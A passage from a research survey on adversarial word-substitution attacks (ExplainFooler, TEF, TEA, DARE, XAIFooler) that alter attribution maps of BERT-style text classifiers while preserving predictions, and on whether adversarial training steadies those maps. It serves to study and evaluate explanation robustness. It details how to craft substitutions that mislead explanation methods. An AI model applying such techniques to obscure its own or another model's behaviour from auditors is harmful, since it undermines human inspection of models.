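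ExplainFooler keeps the passing substitute whose map is furthest from the original. Sinha and colleagues measured this distance in two ways. The first is the L2 norm of the difference between the maps, which is 0.66 for the film example. The second is the shift in the map's "location of mass", the average word position weighted by the scores. In the film example, this location moves by only about a quarter of a word, although the most important word has changed. The second measure is also poorly suited to Integrated Gradients, because positive and negative scores can nearly cancel in the denominator and put the location far outside the text.

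On SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, the L2 version changed the average Spearman correlation between original and attacked maps as follows. The random control picks any substitute that passes the constraints.

| Model and method | Words changed | Attack | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, IG | under 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| DistilBERT, IG | 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa, IG | under 10% | 0.64 | 0.81 |
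| RoBERTa, IG | 40–50% | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| DistilBERT, LIME | under 10% | 0.64 | 0.79 |

DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT. Sinha and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained BERT, whose correlations were mostly lower still.

These averages understate the damage because Sinha and colleagues set negative correlations to zero, arguing that negative values make no sense in a comparison of ranks and drag the average down. But a correlation of −0.4 means that the attack has partly reversed the order. If half the texts scored 0.4 and half −0.4, the average would be 0, but clipping would raise it to 0.2.

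The random control suggests that the search often adds little to the damage, most of which comes from swapping words at all. On IMDB's long reviews, with under 10% of the words changed, the correlation for DistilBERT was 0.69 after the attack and 0.71 after random substitution. With 40–50% changed, the overlap between the top halves of the maps was 0.52 in both cases, almost exactly the chance level.

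The swapped words also may not be synonyms. In one SST-2 example, three substitutions turned "a charming and often affecting journey" into "a beautifull and often afflicted rook". The classifier still predicted a positive review, though its confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.72. It would be strange if the map stayed the same after those changes. The first swap alone, "alluring" for "charming", is a much fairer test.

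### TextExplanationFooler

A word that matters to the prediction isn't necessarily one whose replacement disturbs the map. TextExplanationFooler (TEF), which Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, introduced, therefore ranks words by their effect on the map. It sets each word's embedding to zero in turn, recomputes the map, and measures how far it has moved. It then takes 15 counter-fitted neighbours for each word, removes stop words and different parts of speech, and keeps the substitute that preserves the class and maximizes

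d = (1 − Pearson) / 2

This distance is 0 for perfectly correlated maps and 1 for perfectly opposite ones. The attack needs only the classifier's outputs and the maps, not the classifier's gradients. It doesn't enforce a minimum sentence similarity, but the similarity stayed above 0.7 in most cases.

Ivankay and colleagues also tested TEF much more broadly, attacking saliency maps, IG and attention on AG News, MR, IMDB, Yelp and a set of genuine and fake news articles. They trained a CNN, two LSTMs (one with attention) and three pretrained transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet). TEF lowered the correlations more than random substitution in every combination. For saliency and IG, no architecture was significantly more stable than the others, so switching from an LSTM to a transformer does not solve the problem. Attention weights seemed more stable in transformers than in the LSTM, but within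 BERT they were less stable in later layers.

They also replaced parts of the attack with random choices. Randomizing the order of the words weakened the attack less than randomizing the choice of substitutes, so the new ranking is not the main source of its strength. Attacked texts transferred to other models and explanation methods. With about 10% of words replaced, some transferred attacks lowered the average Pearson correlation by roughly 0.4 more than random substitution did.

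Ivankay and colleagues also compiled lists of the most frequent replacements, which reduced the correlation on new texts without any access to the classifier during the attack. Some of the listed "synonyms" are poor, such as "cinematographic" for "movie", "tar" for "oil" and "goldman" for "reuters". In a news item about Romania, TEF's changes included replacing "rumsfeld" with "clinton", which kept the category the same but made the news about a different person. The Pearson correlation fell to −0.07, while the confidence in the category "World" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97.

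### TransformerExplanationAttack and the size of the change

An attack can always do more damage by changing the text more. To address this, *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) introduced a new attack and a new score. The attack, TransformerExplanationAttack (TEA), keeps TEF's word ranking but takes its 15 substitutes per word from a masked language model, a network that guesses hidden words from their context. To save time, TEA hides up to 15% of the text at once.

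In one example, TEA changed the attribution map more than TEF did while keeping the text much closer to the original. For "press the delete key", TEF produced "newspaper the delete key", with a Pearson correlation of 0.6 between the maps and a text similarity of 0.80. TEA produced "hit the delete key", with a correlation of −0.05 and a similarity of 0.98.

The new score, the Lipschitz-style ratio r(s) of attribution distance to text distance, captures this. In the film example, suppose a sentence encoder gives the two texts a similarity of 0.90, so that they are 0.10 apart. With an attribution distance based on the cosine,

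r = [(1 − 0.64) / 2] / (1 − 0.90) = 0.18 / 0.10 ≈ 1.8

Since r(s) is a maximum over all permitted changes to the text, a single pair gives only a lower bound.

The attribution distance differs between papers. TEA and TEF both use the Pearson version, which would give 0.62 / 0.10 ≈ 6.2 for the same two maps. TEA's formal definition also halves the text distance, which would double the result to about 12, but the values printed beside its examples fit the unhalved distance. For "newspaper the delete key", (1 − 0.6)/2 divided by 0.20 is 1.0, close to the printed 1.1.

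DARE, the attack on medical text classifiers, uses the cosine. Ivankay and colleagues don't give the formula for the distance, but it can be recovered from their results as (1 − cosine)/2. Dividing this by one minus the text similarity gives a value within 4% of the printed r for nine of the twelve combinations of dataset and method on standardly trained models. The other three differ more, as one would expect if Ivankay and colleagues average the ratios over texts instead of dividing the averages. Values of r from TEA and DARE are therefore on different scales.

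Ivankay and colleagues ran TEA on the same five datasets and six architectures as TEF. They scored each attack by the area under the curve of the ratio plotted against the share of words replaced. When sentence encoders measured the text distance, TEA's area was 30% to 50% larger than TEF's for most combinations of model and explanation method. When the increase in perplexity was the text distance, it was 50% to 150% larger. They conclude that TEA estimates the worst case better, which seems right but limited.

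But TEA, like A2T-MLM, can pick words that fit the context and still change the meaning. In a sports item, TEA changed "peek at the week: ben vs. the streak" to "peek at the playoffs: ben vs. the steelers", and the encoder gave the two a similarity of 0.97. Small errors in similarity have a large effect at this level, since going from 0.97 to 0.98 raises the ratio by half. If the encoder's similarity score is too high after a change of meaning, the classifier's explanations therefore look very unstable.

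### DARE and medical text

General language models are poor at predicting words in clinical notes. For DARE, Ivankay and colleagues hid each word in turn and checked whether it was among a model's top five predictions. On hospital discharge summaries, DistilBERT scored 0.580, while Clinical-Longformer, which was trained on such summaries, scored 0.867. They used the best model for each dataset to propose substitute words.

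DARE also needs less computation to rank the words. It uses the gradient of the attribution distance with respect to the embeddings instead of masking the words one by one, so it needs access to gradients. Like virtual adversarial training, it evaluates this gradient at a slightly shifted copy of the text, because the gradient at the text itself is zero.

DARE may replace at most 5% of the words in drug reviews and cancer research abstracts, and 0.5% in discharge summaries, with three to five candidates per word. An abstract or summary can have several labels, all of which must stay the same. Ivankay and colleagues measured text similarity with an encoder trained on medical sentences.

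The table lists the average cosine similarity between original and attacked maps for models with standard training, followed by r. DeepLIFT is an attribution method that compares each unit's activation on the text with its activation on a baseline.

| Dataset and classifier | Saliency | DeepLIFT | IG | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts, BioLinkBERT | 0.67; 0.76 | −0.09; 2.6 | 0.06; 2.2 | 0.66; 0.77 |
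| Drug reviews, RoBERTa | 0.89; 0.69 | 0.25; 4.1 | 0.48; 3.3 | 0.72; 2.1 |
| Discharge summaries, Clinical-Longformer | 0.35; 3.1 | 0.08; 2.9 | 0.00; 2.8 | 0.70; 0.94 |

The most striking result is for IG on discharge summaries, where the average cosine is zero even though the attack may replace only about a dozen words out of an average of 2,500. DeepLIFT does little better.

The comparison that makes attention look much steadier is unfair. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated maps would have a clearly positive cosine. The same applies to saliency if DARE uses absolute slopes, as TEF does. Pearson correlation would have been better for comparing methods.

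The two scores can also rank the classifiers differently. IG is most stable on drug reviews by the cosine (0.48) but least stable there by r (3.3). The value of r is high because the attacked reviews stayed closer to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.92 against 0.79 for the cancer abstracts. Whether this counts in favour of r depends on how far one trusts the encoder. In one drug review, the attack changed "amazing results" to "numerous results" and "hair loss" to "scalp loss". The medical encoder rated the similarity at 1.0, even though the first change removed the patient's claim that the results were good. The classifier's confidence fell from 1.0 to 0.77.

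### Attacking LIME

In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) first measured how much LIME's explanations vary without any attack. They ran LIME on unchanged texts, varying the number of altered copies it generates for each text from 1,000 to 7,000, and compared the explanations with those from the default of 5,000. The average similarity was 71.5% on IMDB and 82% and 84% on two other datasets.

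Sinha and colleagues used only 500 copies. Burger and colleagues argue that using so few greatly overestimates LIME's instability, since explanations vary most when there are few copies. They also object that ExplainFooler may replace the most important words, which naturally changes the explanation.

XAIFooler does not change stop words or the k words with the highest LIME scores. It ranks the remaining words by how much deleting each one changes the prediction, then tries replacing them with neighbours from counter-fitted embeddings that are the same part of speech. The altered text must keep its predicted class and stay above a threshold of similarity to the original. The number of replacements is limited, and the original top k words must still appear in the new explanation.

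XAIFooler's objective is to minimize rank-biased overlap. This compares the top word of each list, then the top two, the top three and so on, and gives less weight to each further step:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × (share in common among the top d words)

The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. For the two film maps, the shares are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1. Stopping at four words and rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives 0.29 for p = 0.5 and 0.50 for p = 0.9. Unlike Spearman's correlation or tau, this measure gives more weight to changes at the top than at the bottom. It can also compare lists that contain different words, which is useful because the replaced word is missing from the second list.

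In one of Burger and colleagues' examples, a patient describes a rash and joint pain, and the classifier predicts peptic ulcers. Replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved "joint" from third to eleventh place in the explanation without changing the prediction. This is more troubling than most of the earlier examples because neither swap involves the symptoms. Burger and colleagues report that XAIFooler beat all their baseline attacks by large margins.

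Even so, a greedy search probably doesn't find the worst case, because it accepts or rejects each swap by its immediate effect and can miss two swaps that only do damage together. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) notes that previous attacks on LIME followed a procedure like TextFooler's, and examines other search methods.

### Is the method or the model unstable?

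All these attacks count a changed map as a fault in the explanation if the predicted class stays the same. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) rejects this inference. A deep network reduces a long computation to one of a few classes, so an unchanged class is very weak evidence that the computation is unchanged. If the network now relies on other words, a faithful method should return a different map.

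An attack can preserve the predicted class while removing most of the evidence for it. When ExplainFooler changed "a sometimes tedious film" to "a occasionally exasperating flick", the classifier still labelled the review negative, but its confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57. Even a small change in confidence can hide a large change in the underlying score. In the "hit the delete key" example, confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.95, but the log-odds fell from 4.6 to 2.9, a drop of more than a third.

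Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to separate the two possible causes experimentally. They left the text unchanged and added random noise to the classifier's output probabilities before passing them to the explanation method. For comparison, they added noise to the word embeddings, choosing the amounts so that accuracy was similar in both conditions. They tested LIME and two methods based on Shapley values, a game theory rule for dividing credit among contributors. They ran these tests on CNN, LSTM and BERT classifiers and four datasets.

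Kendall's tau fell steadily as noise in the embeddings increased, but stayed the same at every level of noise in the outputs. Tang and colleagues conclude that unstable explanations are more likely to come from the model than from the method.

The conclusion may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. In their formula, the noise ε depends on the class and not on the altered copy of the text. The perturbed probability of the predicted class is then

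p̃ = (p + ε) / (1 + the sum of the noise over all classes)

If the noise is the same for every copy, this adds one constant to all the probabilities and divides them by another. If the simplified LIME that Tang and colleagues describe has an intercept, every word's weight is then divided by the same number. As long as that number is positive, the ranking cannot change, however unstable the method is in other ways. Independent noise for each copy would have tested the method's stability, but noise with a variance of up to 1, added to probabilities between 0 and 1, should have disturbed the rankings considerably. The perfectly flat results suggest that the noise was shared.

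Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, propose to change the test itself. They count two inputs as similar only if they are close to each other and the model gives them similar scores for the predicted class, before any conversion to probabilities:

|F_y(x) − F_y(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ

An explanation method is robust if its maps for such inputs are close on average. The aim is to detect weaknesses of the method without penalizing it for weaknesses of the model.

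Kiourti and colleagues tested this only on images: handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays. For each dataset, they trained a good model and a deliberately poor one, and used a generative network to produce similar images. Their measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both models. An older sensitivity measure gave different orders. On the photographs, it ranked IG last for the good model and fourth for the poor one. They take the consistent order as a sign that their measure evaluates the explanation methods rather than the model.

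The apparent robustness may instead come from measuring plain L2 distance between maps, which makes any method with generally small scores look robust. This method's scores may well be small on both models. Kiourti and colleagues also set a loose limit on the output, deliberately choosing a high δ (5.0 in their example images). With two classes, a change of 5 in the log-odds can take a confidence of 0.99 to below 0.5, and only the separate requirement to keep the class prevents this.

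A strict limit on how much the output may change would be easy to add and would improve the attacks on text classifiers. It would exclude the "exasperating flick" and probably many of TEF's stranger substitutions. But it would not completely answer the objection, because the output of the classifier that scores a text by its strongest word alone can stay within such a limit even when all the credit correctly moves to another word.

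Kiourti and colleagues also found that IG and gradient times input, which had low robustness, did better on a test of fidelity to the model. SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the input, was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity. One would expect this if some methods are stable because they blur real changes in the model.

Recent tests on generative language models leave the same question open. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) present a method for explaining which earlier tokens led a model to produce the next one. It combines attention, the curvature of the output and the effect of masking each token. To test its stability, they add random noise to the embeddings and measure how much each token's score varies. They also rewrite active sentences as passive ones, match up the words, and compute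 Spearman's correlation between the two sets of scores. Finally, they vary the model's sampling settings, such as temperature.

HETA did better than the other methods on all three tests. When the sampling settings varied, its faithfulness and alignment scores on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 changed by less than 1%, while those of the other methods changed by more than 2%, but this test didn't measure changes in the maps themselves. None of the three tests involves a search for a worst case or requires the model's output distribution to stay the same. The active-passive test is still useful for classifiers, since putting a sentence in the passive preserves its meaning much more reliably than replacing words with their nearest neighbours.

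For a single attack, one can check more directly whether the change in the map reflects a change in the classifier or a fault in the explanation method. Suppose a word swap shifts attribution from "clever" to "moving". One can delete each of these two words in turn, first from the original text and then from the attacked text, and record how far the classifier's score falls. If "moving" has also become the more important word by this test, the change in the map was correct. If the deletions have the same effects in both texts, the explanation method is more likely at fault. Deletion has its own problems, but it tests the model's behaviour without relying on the disputed map.

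The dispute matters less when the aim is to compare two classifiers. If a standard and an adversarially trained model are tested with the same explanation method and equally strong attacks, the method's general weaknesses affect both, so a large difference in stability probably comes from the models. It could still mean either that the adversarially trained model relies on the input words more consistently or that its gradients suit the method better.

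## Whether adversarially trained text classifiers give more stable attributions

Three papers compare the attribution maps of text classifiers trained adversarially and classifiers given standard training, and their results disagree. Sinha and colleagues found less stable maps in their adversarially trained model. Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness*, found no overall difference. Ivankay and colleagues, in the paper that introduced DARE, found more stable maps. All three used word-substitution adversarial training.

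### The same networks with both kinds of training

Chen and Ji trained an LSTM, a CNN, BERT and DeBERTa (a later relative of BERT) on SST-2, IMDB, AG News and TREC, a small set of questions sorted into six types. They used TextFooler and PWWS as attacks. PWWS takes synonyms from the dictionary WordNet and also replaces names with similar names. For adversarial training, they attacked the training texts, added the adversarial examples to the training set, retrained the network, and repeated this three to five times.

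They then attacked the test texts and used Kendall's tau to compare the IG map of each original text with that of its altered version. Four networks, four datasets and two attacks give 32 comparisons between standard and adversarial training. (Both kinds of training served as baselines for FLAT, their own method, which also trains the importance of words.)

Tau rose in 14 comparisons, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 6. The average change was about +0.001, though single changes ranged from −0.14 to +0.10. Adversarial training therefore had no general effect on the stability of these maps, but the older networks and the transformers seem to differ:

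| Measure | LSTM and CNN | BERT and DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| IG, Kendall's tau | 10 up, 3 down, 3 equal | 4 up, 9 down, 3 equal |
| IG, overlap of top five words | 11 up, 3 down, 2 equal | 4 up, 10 down, 2 equal |
| LIME, Kendall's tau | 10 up, 2 down, 4 equal | 2 up, 8 down, 6 equal |

The three rows describe the same trained models, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate experiments. The comparisons are not independent either, because each standard model appears twice, once per attack. If they were independent, a split as uneven as the top row's would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The differences are also small. For IG, tau rose by 0.02 on average in the LSTM and CNN and fell by 0.02 in the transformers.

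Adversarial training hardly made some of these models more robust. BERT's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler rose only from 4.7% to 5.6%, and the CNN's from 2.0% to 2.5%, so there is little reason to expect that the training improved their saliency maps.

But weak training can't explain the overall result, because the models that gained more robustness did not gain more stability. Across the 32 comparisons, the correlation between the gain in accuracy under attack and the change in tau is about −0.03. On AG News, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 11.8% to 30.7%, while its tau fell from 0.39 to 0.25, the largest fall in any comparison. DeBERTa gained 22 points under PWWS on the same dataset, but its tau stayed at 0.65. The LSTM on IMDB is one of the few cases where both improved substantially. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose by 29 points, and its tau rose from 0.53 to 0.60.

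Training that went badly may partly explain the largest falls in tau. When Chen and Ji trained BERT on AG News with TextFooler examples, tau fell by 0.14 and accuracy on unaltered texts fell by 3.3 points. The next largest fall in tau, 0.11 for the LSTM on TREC under TextFooler, came with a 3.2-point drop in accuracy. No other model lost as much accuracy. When BERT was trained on AG News with PWWS examples instead, it kept nearly all its accuracy, and tau rose by 0.01. Chen and Ji ran each setting only once, so a second run with TextFooler examples might not show the same fall.

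### When the prediction flips

These tau values do not quite measure attribution stability, which requires the prediction to stay the same. If the prediction changes, the saliency map should change too. The altered texts come from attacks that try to flip the prediction and usually succeed. On SST-2, TextFooler lowered the accuracy of standard BERT from 91.3% to 4.7%, flipping about 95% of the predictions that had been correct.

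Chen and Ji compare attribution maps for the same class, so that a changed verdict doesn't lead them to compare reasons for one verdict with reasons for the other. They compare the map for "positive" on the original text with the map for "positive" on the altered text, do the same for "negative", and average the two results. This is only a partial correction, because the attack has still removed much of the evidence for the original verdict.

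Adversarial training can also make attributions appear more stable by reducing the share of pairs whose prediction flips. Under TextFooler, the standard LSTM kept almost none of its correct predictions on IMDB, while the adversarially trained one kept about a third. Suppose that in both models tau averages 0.53 for pairs with a flipped prediction and 0.74 for pairs with an unchanged one. If the average covers both kinds of pair, it would be 0.53 for the standard model and 0.60 for the adversarially trained one. These match the published values, even though the example assumes no gain in stability for either kind of pair.

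The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because TextFooler stops as soon as the prediction flips. It tends to change more words when a model is harder to fool, and attribution maps change more when more words change. A more robust model could therefore look less stable only because the attack changed more words in its texts. Chen and Ji report neither the share of words changed nor separate tau values for flipped and unflipped pairs, so readers can't correct for either bias.

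In some examples, the prediction does stay the same after the attack. The attack changed "jacquot's tosca is a treat" to "jacquot's tosca is a cure", and the adversarially trained LSTM classified both as positive, but the most important word changed from "treat" to "is". This is a real failure of stability, although it is hard to tell what the altered sentence means.

### An adversarially trained BERT without its control

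Sinha and colleagues used ExplainFooler, which accepts only word substitutes that keep the predicted class. They trained BERT on adversarial examples that TextFooler produced by attacking all the SST-2 training texts and 10,000 each from IMDB and AG News. They compared its attribution maps with those of standard-trained DistilBERT and RoBERTa. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between original and attacked maps when the attack maximized the L2 distance and changed under 10% of the words.

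| Method and dataset | BERT, adversarial | DistilBERT, standard | RoBERTa, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, SST-2 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| IG, IMDB | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| IG, AG News | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| LIME, SST-2 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| LIME, AG News | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

For integrated gradients (IG), the adversarially trained model had the least stable maps on every dataset, by a wide margin on IMDB and AG News. Its maps also changed more than the other models' when the substitutes were random, so the instability is not limited to substitutes chosen by the search. On AG News, for example, the correlation after random swaps was 0.63, compared with 0.86 for DistilBERT and 0.82 for RoBERTa.

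Its predictions, meanwhile, were steadier than DistilBERT's. After four word changes, its average confidence in the correct class was 0.91 on all three datasets, while DistilBERT's had dropped to between 0.82 and 0.84. Steadier predictions clearly don't guarantee steadier maps. (RoBERTa stayed at 0.98 without any adversarial training.)

These results can't show that adversarial training made BERT's maps less stable, because Sinha and colleagues did not test BERT with standard training. Pretrained models can differ a great deal in stability before anyone trains them adversarially. In Chen and Ji's experiments, tau under TextFooler was 0.35 for standard BERT and 0.64 for standard DeBERTa on SST-2, and 0.38 and 0.71 on IMDB. Differences this large between two standard models could easily account for a gap of 0.12 on SST-2.

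The same experiments provide a rough version of the missing control. Hanjie Chen and Yangfeng Ji also co-wrote the ExplainFooler paper, and both papers used TextFooler on similar numbers of training texts. Adversarial training with TextFooler examples lowered BERT's tau by 0.02 on SST-2, 0.04 on IMDB and 0.14 on AG News. The gaps that Sinha and colleagues found rank the datasets in the same order. BERT's maps may therefore have been less stable to begin with and become slightly less so with adversarial training. This reading is tentative because it relies on flipped pairs and, for AG News, on the run that lost accuracy.

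LIME on AG News appears to show the opposite, with the adversarially trained model ahead at 0.70. Its lead grows when the attack changes 40–50% of the words, where it scores 0.59 against 0.44 and 0.43 for the other two models, and it also leads after random swaps. But when the attack maximizes the shift in the location of mass, the model ranks last once more than 10% of the words have changed. It also has the lowest overlap between the top halves of the maps under the L2 attack, at 0.56 against 0.62 for DistilBERT and 0.60 for RoBERTa. The stability ranking therefore depends on the measure, even for the same maps.

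That makes the LIME reversal weak evidence for a benefit, and the sampling noise from using only 500 altered copies per explanation weakens it further. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) also warns that some similarity measures exaggerate instability and may have led earlier work to inaccurate conclusions. It proposes weighting the comparison by synonymity, so that a synonym of the original word no longer counts as a complete mismatch.

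### Medical text classifiers

The most favourable results come from Ivankay and colleagues, who did compare each classifier with its own standard version. They used A2T for adversarial training, with adversarial examples for 30% of the texts in each batch. Then they attacked the explanations with DARE. The average cosine similarity between original and attacked maps changed as follows from standard to adversarial training:

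| Dataset | Saliency | DeepLIFT | IG | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts | 0.67 → 0.81 | −0.09 → 0.09 | 0.06 → 0.46 | 0.66 → 0.74 |
| Drug reviews | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.25 → 0.36 | 0.48 → 0.49 | 0.72 → 0.78 |
| Discharge summaries | 0.35 → 0.44 | 0.08 → 0.12 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.70 → 0.76 |

The cosine rose in 11 of the 12 cases. For IG, however, one gain was large, one was negligible and one case showed no gain. Even the large gain left the average cosine below 0.5. In the Zoloft review, replacing "happier" with "anything" had largely reversed the standard model's map. The attack on the adversarially trained model replaced "happier" with "stronger", and the cosine was −0.05 instead of −0.32. The map was no longer reversed, but it was still unrelated to the original.

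The gain on cancer abstracts looks large next to the standard deviations (0.27 before and 0.23 after). If these measure the spread over individual abstracts, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gain. But if they measure the spread over the three cross-validation folds, the gain is only about two standard errors.

The ratio r, attribution distance divided by text distance, improved in all 12 cases, including the one where the cosine stayed at zero. For IG on discharge summaries, r fell from 2.8 to 2.5. The attribution distance was the same for both models, (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5. What changed was the average similarity between the original and attacked texts, which fell from 0.82 to 0.80:

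0.5 / (1 − 0.82) = 2.8, and 0.5 / (1 − 0.80) = 2.5

The whole improvement therefore comes from the denominator, as does most of the improvement for DeepLIFT on this dataset, where r fell from 2.9 to 1.9. If the text similarity had stayed at 0.84 instead of dropping to 0.77, r would have fallen only to about 2.75.

Lower text similarity could still indicate stability if the attack had to change the text more to alter the attributions as much. This would be convincing if DARE searched for the closest text with that effect. Ivankay and colleagues describe DARE as maximizing r, but the algorithm they list chooses substitutes by attribution distance without considering text similarity, so a closer text might have changed the attributions nearly as much. This problem doesn't arise on cancer abstracts, where text similarities were the same for both models, so the improvement in r comes from the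 attribution maps.

It is also unclear whether robustness produced the improvement. Accuracy under attack rose only from 0.88 to 0.89 on cancer abstracts, the dataset with the large gain for IG, compared with 0.61 to 0.67 on drug reviews and 0.89 to 0.90 on discharge summaries. The training settings also differed. The standard models trained for 50 epochs and the adversarial ones for 20 or 30. On cancer abstracts, the standard model used a batch size of 128 and the adversarial model used 32. On discharge summaries, the learning rate was forty times higher for standard training.

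On drug reviews, the standard model's loss on unaltered texts was 0.68, almost twice the adversarially trained model's 0.36, although their accuracies were close (0.90 and 0.92). A high loss with high accuracy means that the model assigns high probability to its wrong answers. This is a common result of training for too long. Stopping training earlier might have made the standard model's saliency maps more stable, even without adversarial examples.

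Ivankay and colleagues present their result as agreeing with Sinha and colleagues, whom they cite as having shown that adversarial training improves attribution robustness in text. Sinha and colleagues' tables don't show this. The adversarially trained model had the lowest IG correlations on all three datasets, and there was no standard BERT to compare it with. Sinha and colleagues concluded only that explanations were fragile even for the more robust model.

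### Why the results differ

Architecture is the explanation that the table of 32 comparisons suggests. There is some theory behind it. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) analyses one-layer networks trained against an attacker who can shift every input by up to ε. For such a network, F(x) = H(w·x), the attacker can lower the score w·x by at most

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

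Training against this attack works much like a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to push small weights to zero. For the same network, Integrated Gradients has a closed form:

IG_i = w_i (x_i − x′_i) × [H(w·x) − H(w·x′)] / [w·(x − x′)]

An input with zero weight gets zero attribution, so the map becomes sparser. Changing one input does not change the order of the others, as with gradient saliency in such a network.

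Chen and Ji's CNN has one convolutional layer and their LSTM has one hidden layer, so both are closer to this theory than the twelve-layer BERT. But the classifiers in the DARE paper were all transformers, and their attribution maps mostly became more stable. Transformers can therefore benefit too, though architecture may affect the size of the benefit.

Another possible explanation is that Ivankay and colleagues' adversarially trained models had already seen many of the word swaps that DARE would try. Training and attack used the same language model to propose words, with the same number of candidates and the same limit on changed words. However, the models in the other two papers had much the same advantage. TextFooler and ExplainFooler both take substitutes from counter-fitted neighbours, and Chen and Ji tested each model with the attack they had used to train it.

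The amount of adversarial training differed more. A2T attacked a share of every batch throughout training, while Chen and Ji attacked only 10,000 of the 114,000 AG News texts in each round. Six of their eight changes in tau on that dataset were no larger than 0.01. This is consistent with a small amount of adversarial training having little effect on the saliency maps, although it was enough to raise accuracy under attack by at least 7 points in five of the eight cases.

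The papers' results may also differ because they tested different attribution methods. Adversarial training should improve saliency more reliably than IG, because IG also depends on gradients far from the text. In the DARE results, saliency improved on all three datasets, while IG barely changed on two of them. On cancer abstracts, however, IG improved more than saliency. The other two papers tested only IG and LIME, so they could have missed an improvement in saliency.

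The gains for attention may also be misleading, because adversarial training could have raised the cosine similarity just by making the attention weights more even, without making the maps agree better on which words matter.

The papers also measured similarity differently. The DARE paper used the cosine, which depends mostly on the largest scores, while the other two relied mainly on rank correlations. For example, a map might assign four words scores of 0.90, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, then 0.90, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 after a synonym swap. The cosine is 0.9995, but Kendall's tau is 0 because three of the six pairs of words have reversed order. If adversarial training concentrates attribution on fewer words, it could raise the cosine while lowering tau.

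Limited evidence of such concentration also comes from inside a language model. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many separate features. When the task was to identify a sentence's indirect object, 276 features accounted for 90% of the attribution in an adversarially trained model, against 343 in a standard one. These were similar shares of each model's candidate features (23.1% and 21.3%). The experiment measures attribution to internal features rather than words, and it doesn't test whether attributions change when the text does.

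The measure is unlikely to be the whole explanation either. The overlap of the top five words ignores changes in the order of lower-ranked words, yet in Chen and Ji's results it gave almost the same mixed result as tau, with 15 rises and 13 falls.

Flipped predictions probably distort Chen and Ji's numbers, but they can't explain why the other two papers disagree, because the attacks in both papers preserve the predicted class. The missing control in one and the unmatched training in the other explain that disagreement more simply. A small effect in either direction would be compatible with all three papers. The main exception is the large gain for IG on cancer abstracts, which is worth repeating with matched training.

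### Embedding-space training and newer work

None of these comparisons covers embedding-space adversarial training. No published study seems to have tested how it affects the stability of IG, saliency or LIME under an explanation attack on a text classifier, so the idea that it steadies gradients is still largely untested in text.

The most relevant evidence is about attention weights. *SEAT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more stable replacement for them and gives an example in which two words are replaced with synonyms, so that "This film is just plain horrible" becomes "This movie is just plain terrible". An ordinary model's prediction went from 99.9% negative to 59.2% positive, while a model with adversarial training on the word embeddings stayed at 99.9% negative. But the adversarially trained model's attention weights changed slightly more than the ordinary model's, by 0.014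 against 0.012 on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate another method, but it clearly shows that a prediction can be more stable without the attributions being more stable.

Other papers that seem relevant did not measure attribution stability. In *Attention Meets Perturbations*, Kitada and Iyatomi (2020) compare adversarial training in embedding space with adversarial training of the attention scores in recurrent networks. They measure interpretability by the correlation between attention and gradient-based word importance on the same text. Attention and gradient importance can correlate perfectly on each text and still both change completely after a synonym swap.

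Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, combine virtual adversarial training with a penalty on gradients and a loss that pulls attention towards integrated gradients. They trained four copies of the model from different random starting points, scored words by attention weights scaled by their gradients, and compared the top quarter of words from each copy. The average overlap between two copies (shared words divided by all words in either set) rose from 0.36 to 0.49. This shows better agreement between retrained models but does not test stability when the text changes. Much of the increase may come from the attention loss, which trains every copy's attention towards a similar target.

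No replication of the three direct comparisons in text classifiers seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) compares how several training methods affect attribution stability, but in image models. Sharpness-aware minimization, which favors parameters where small changes hardly raise the loss, did substantially better against random perturbations than against adversarial ones. A replication in text that used only random synonym swaps could therefore overestimate how well attributions would withstand an explanation attack.

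## Training the attributions themselves to be stable

Ordinary adversarial training can leave attribution maps unstable because its loss depends only on the prediction. Two methods for text classifiers also include the explanation in the training objective. FLAT, from Chen and Ji, trains the network to give a word and its substitute the same weight. FAR-IG, from the DARE paper by Ivankay and colleagues, attacks the attribution map during training and penalizes the resulting change in the map. Both methods made maps more stable than ordinary adversarial training did, but stability alone doesn't make the maps better.

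### How FLAT works

FLAT (feature-level adversarial training) gives every word a global importance φ between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from the word's embedding. Because φ depends only on the word, "clever" has the same importance in every review.

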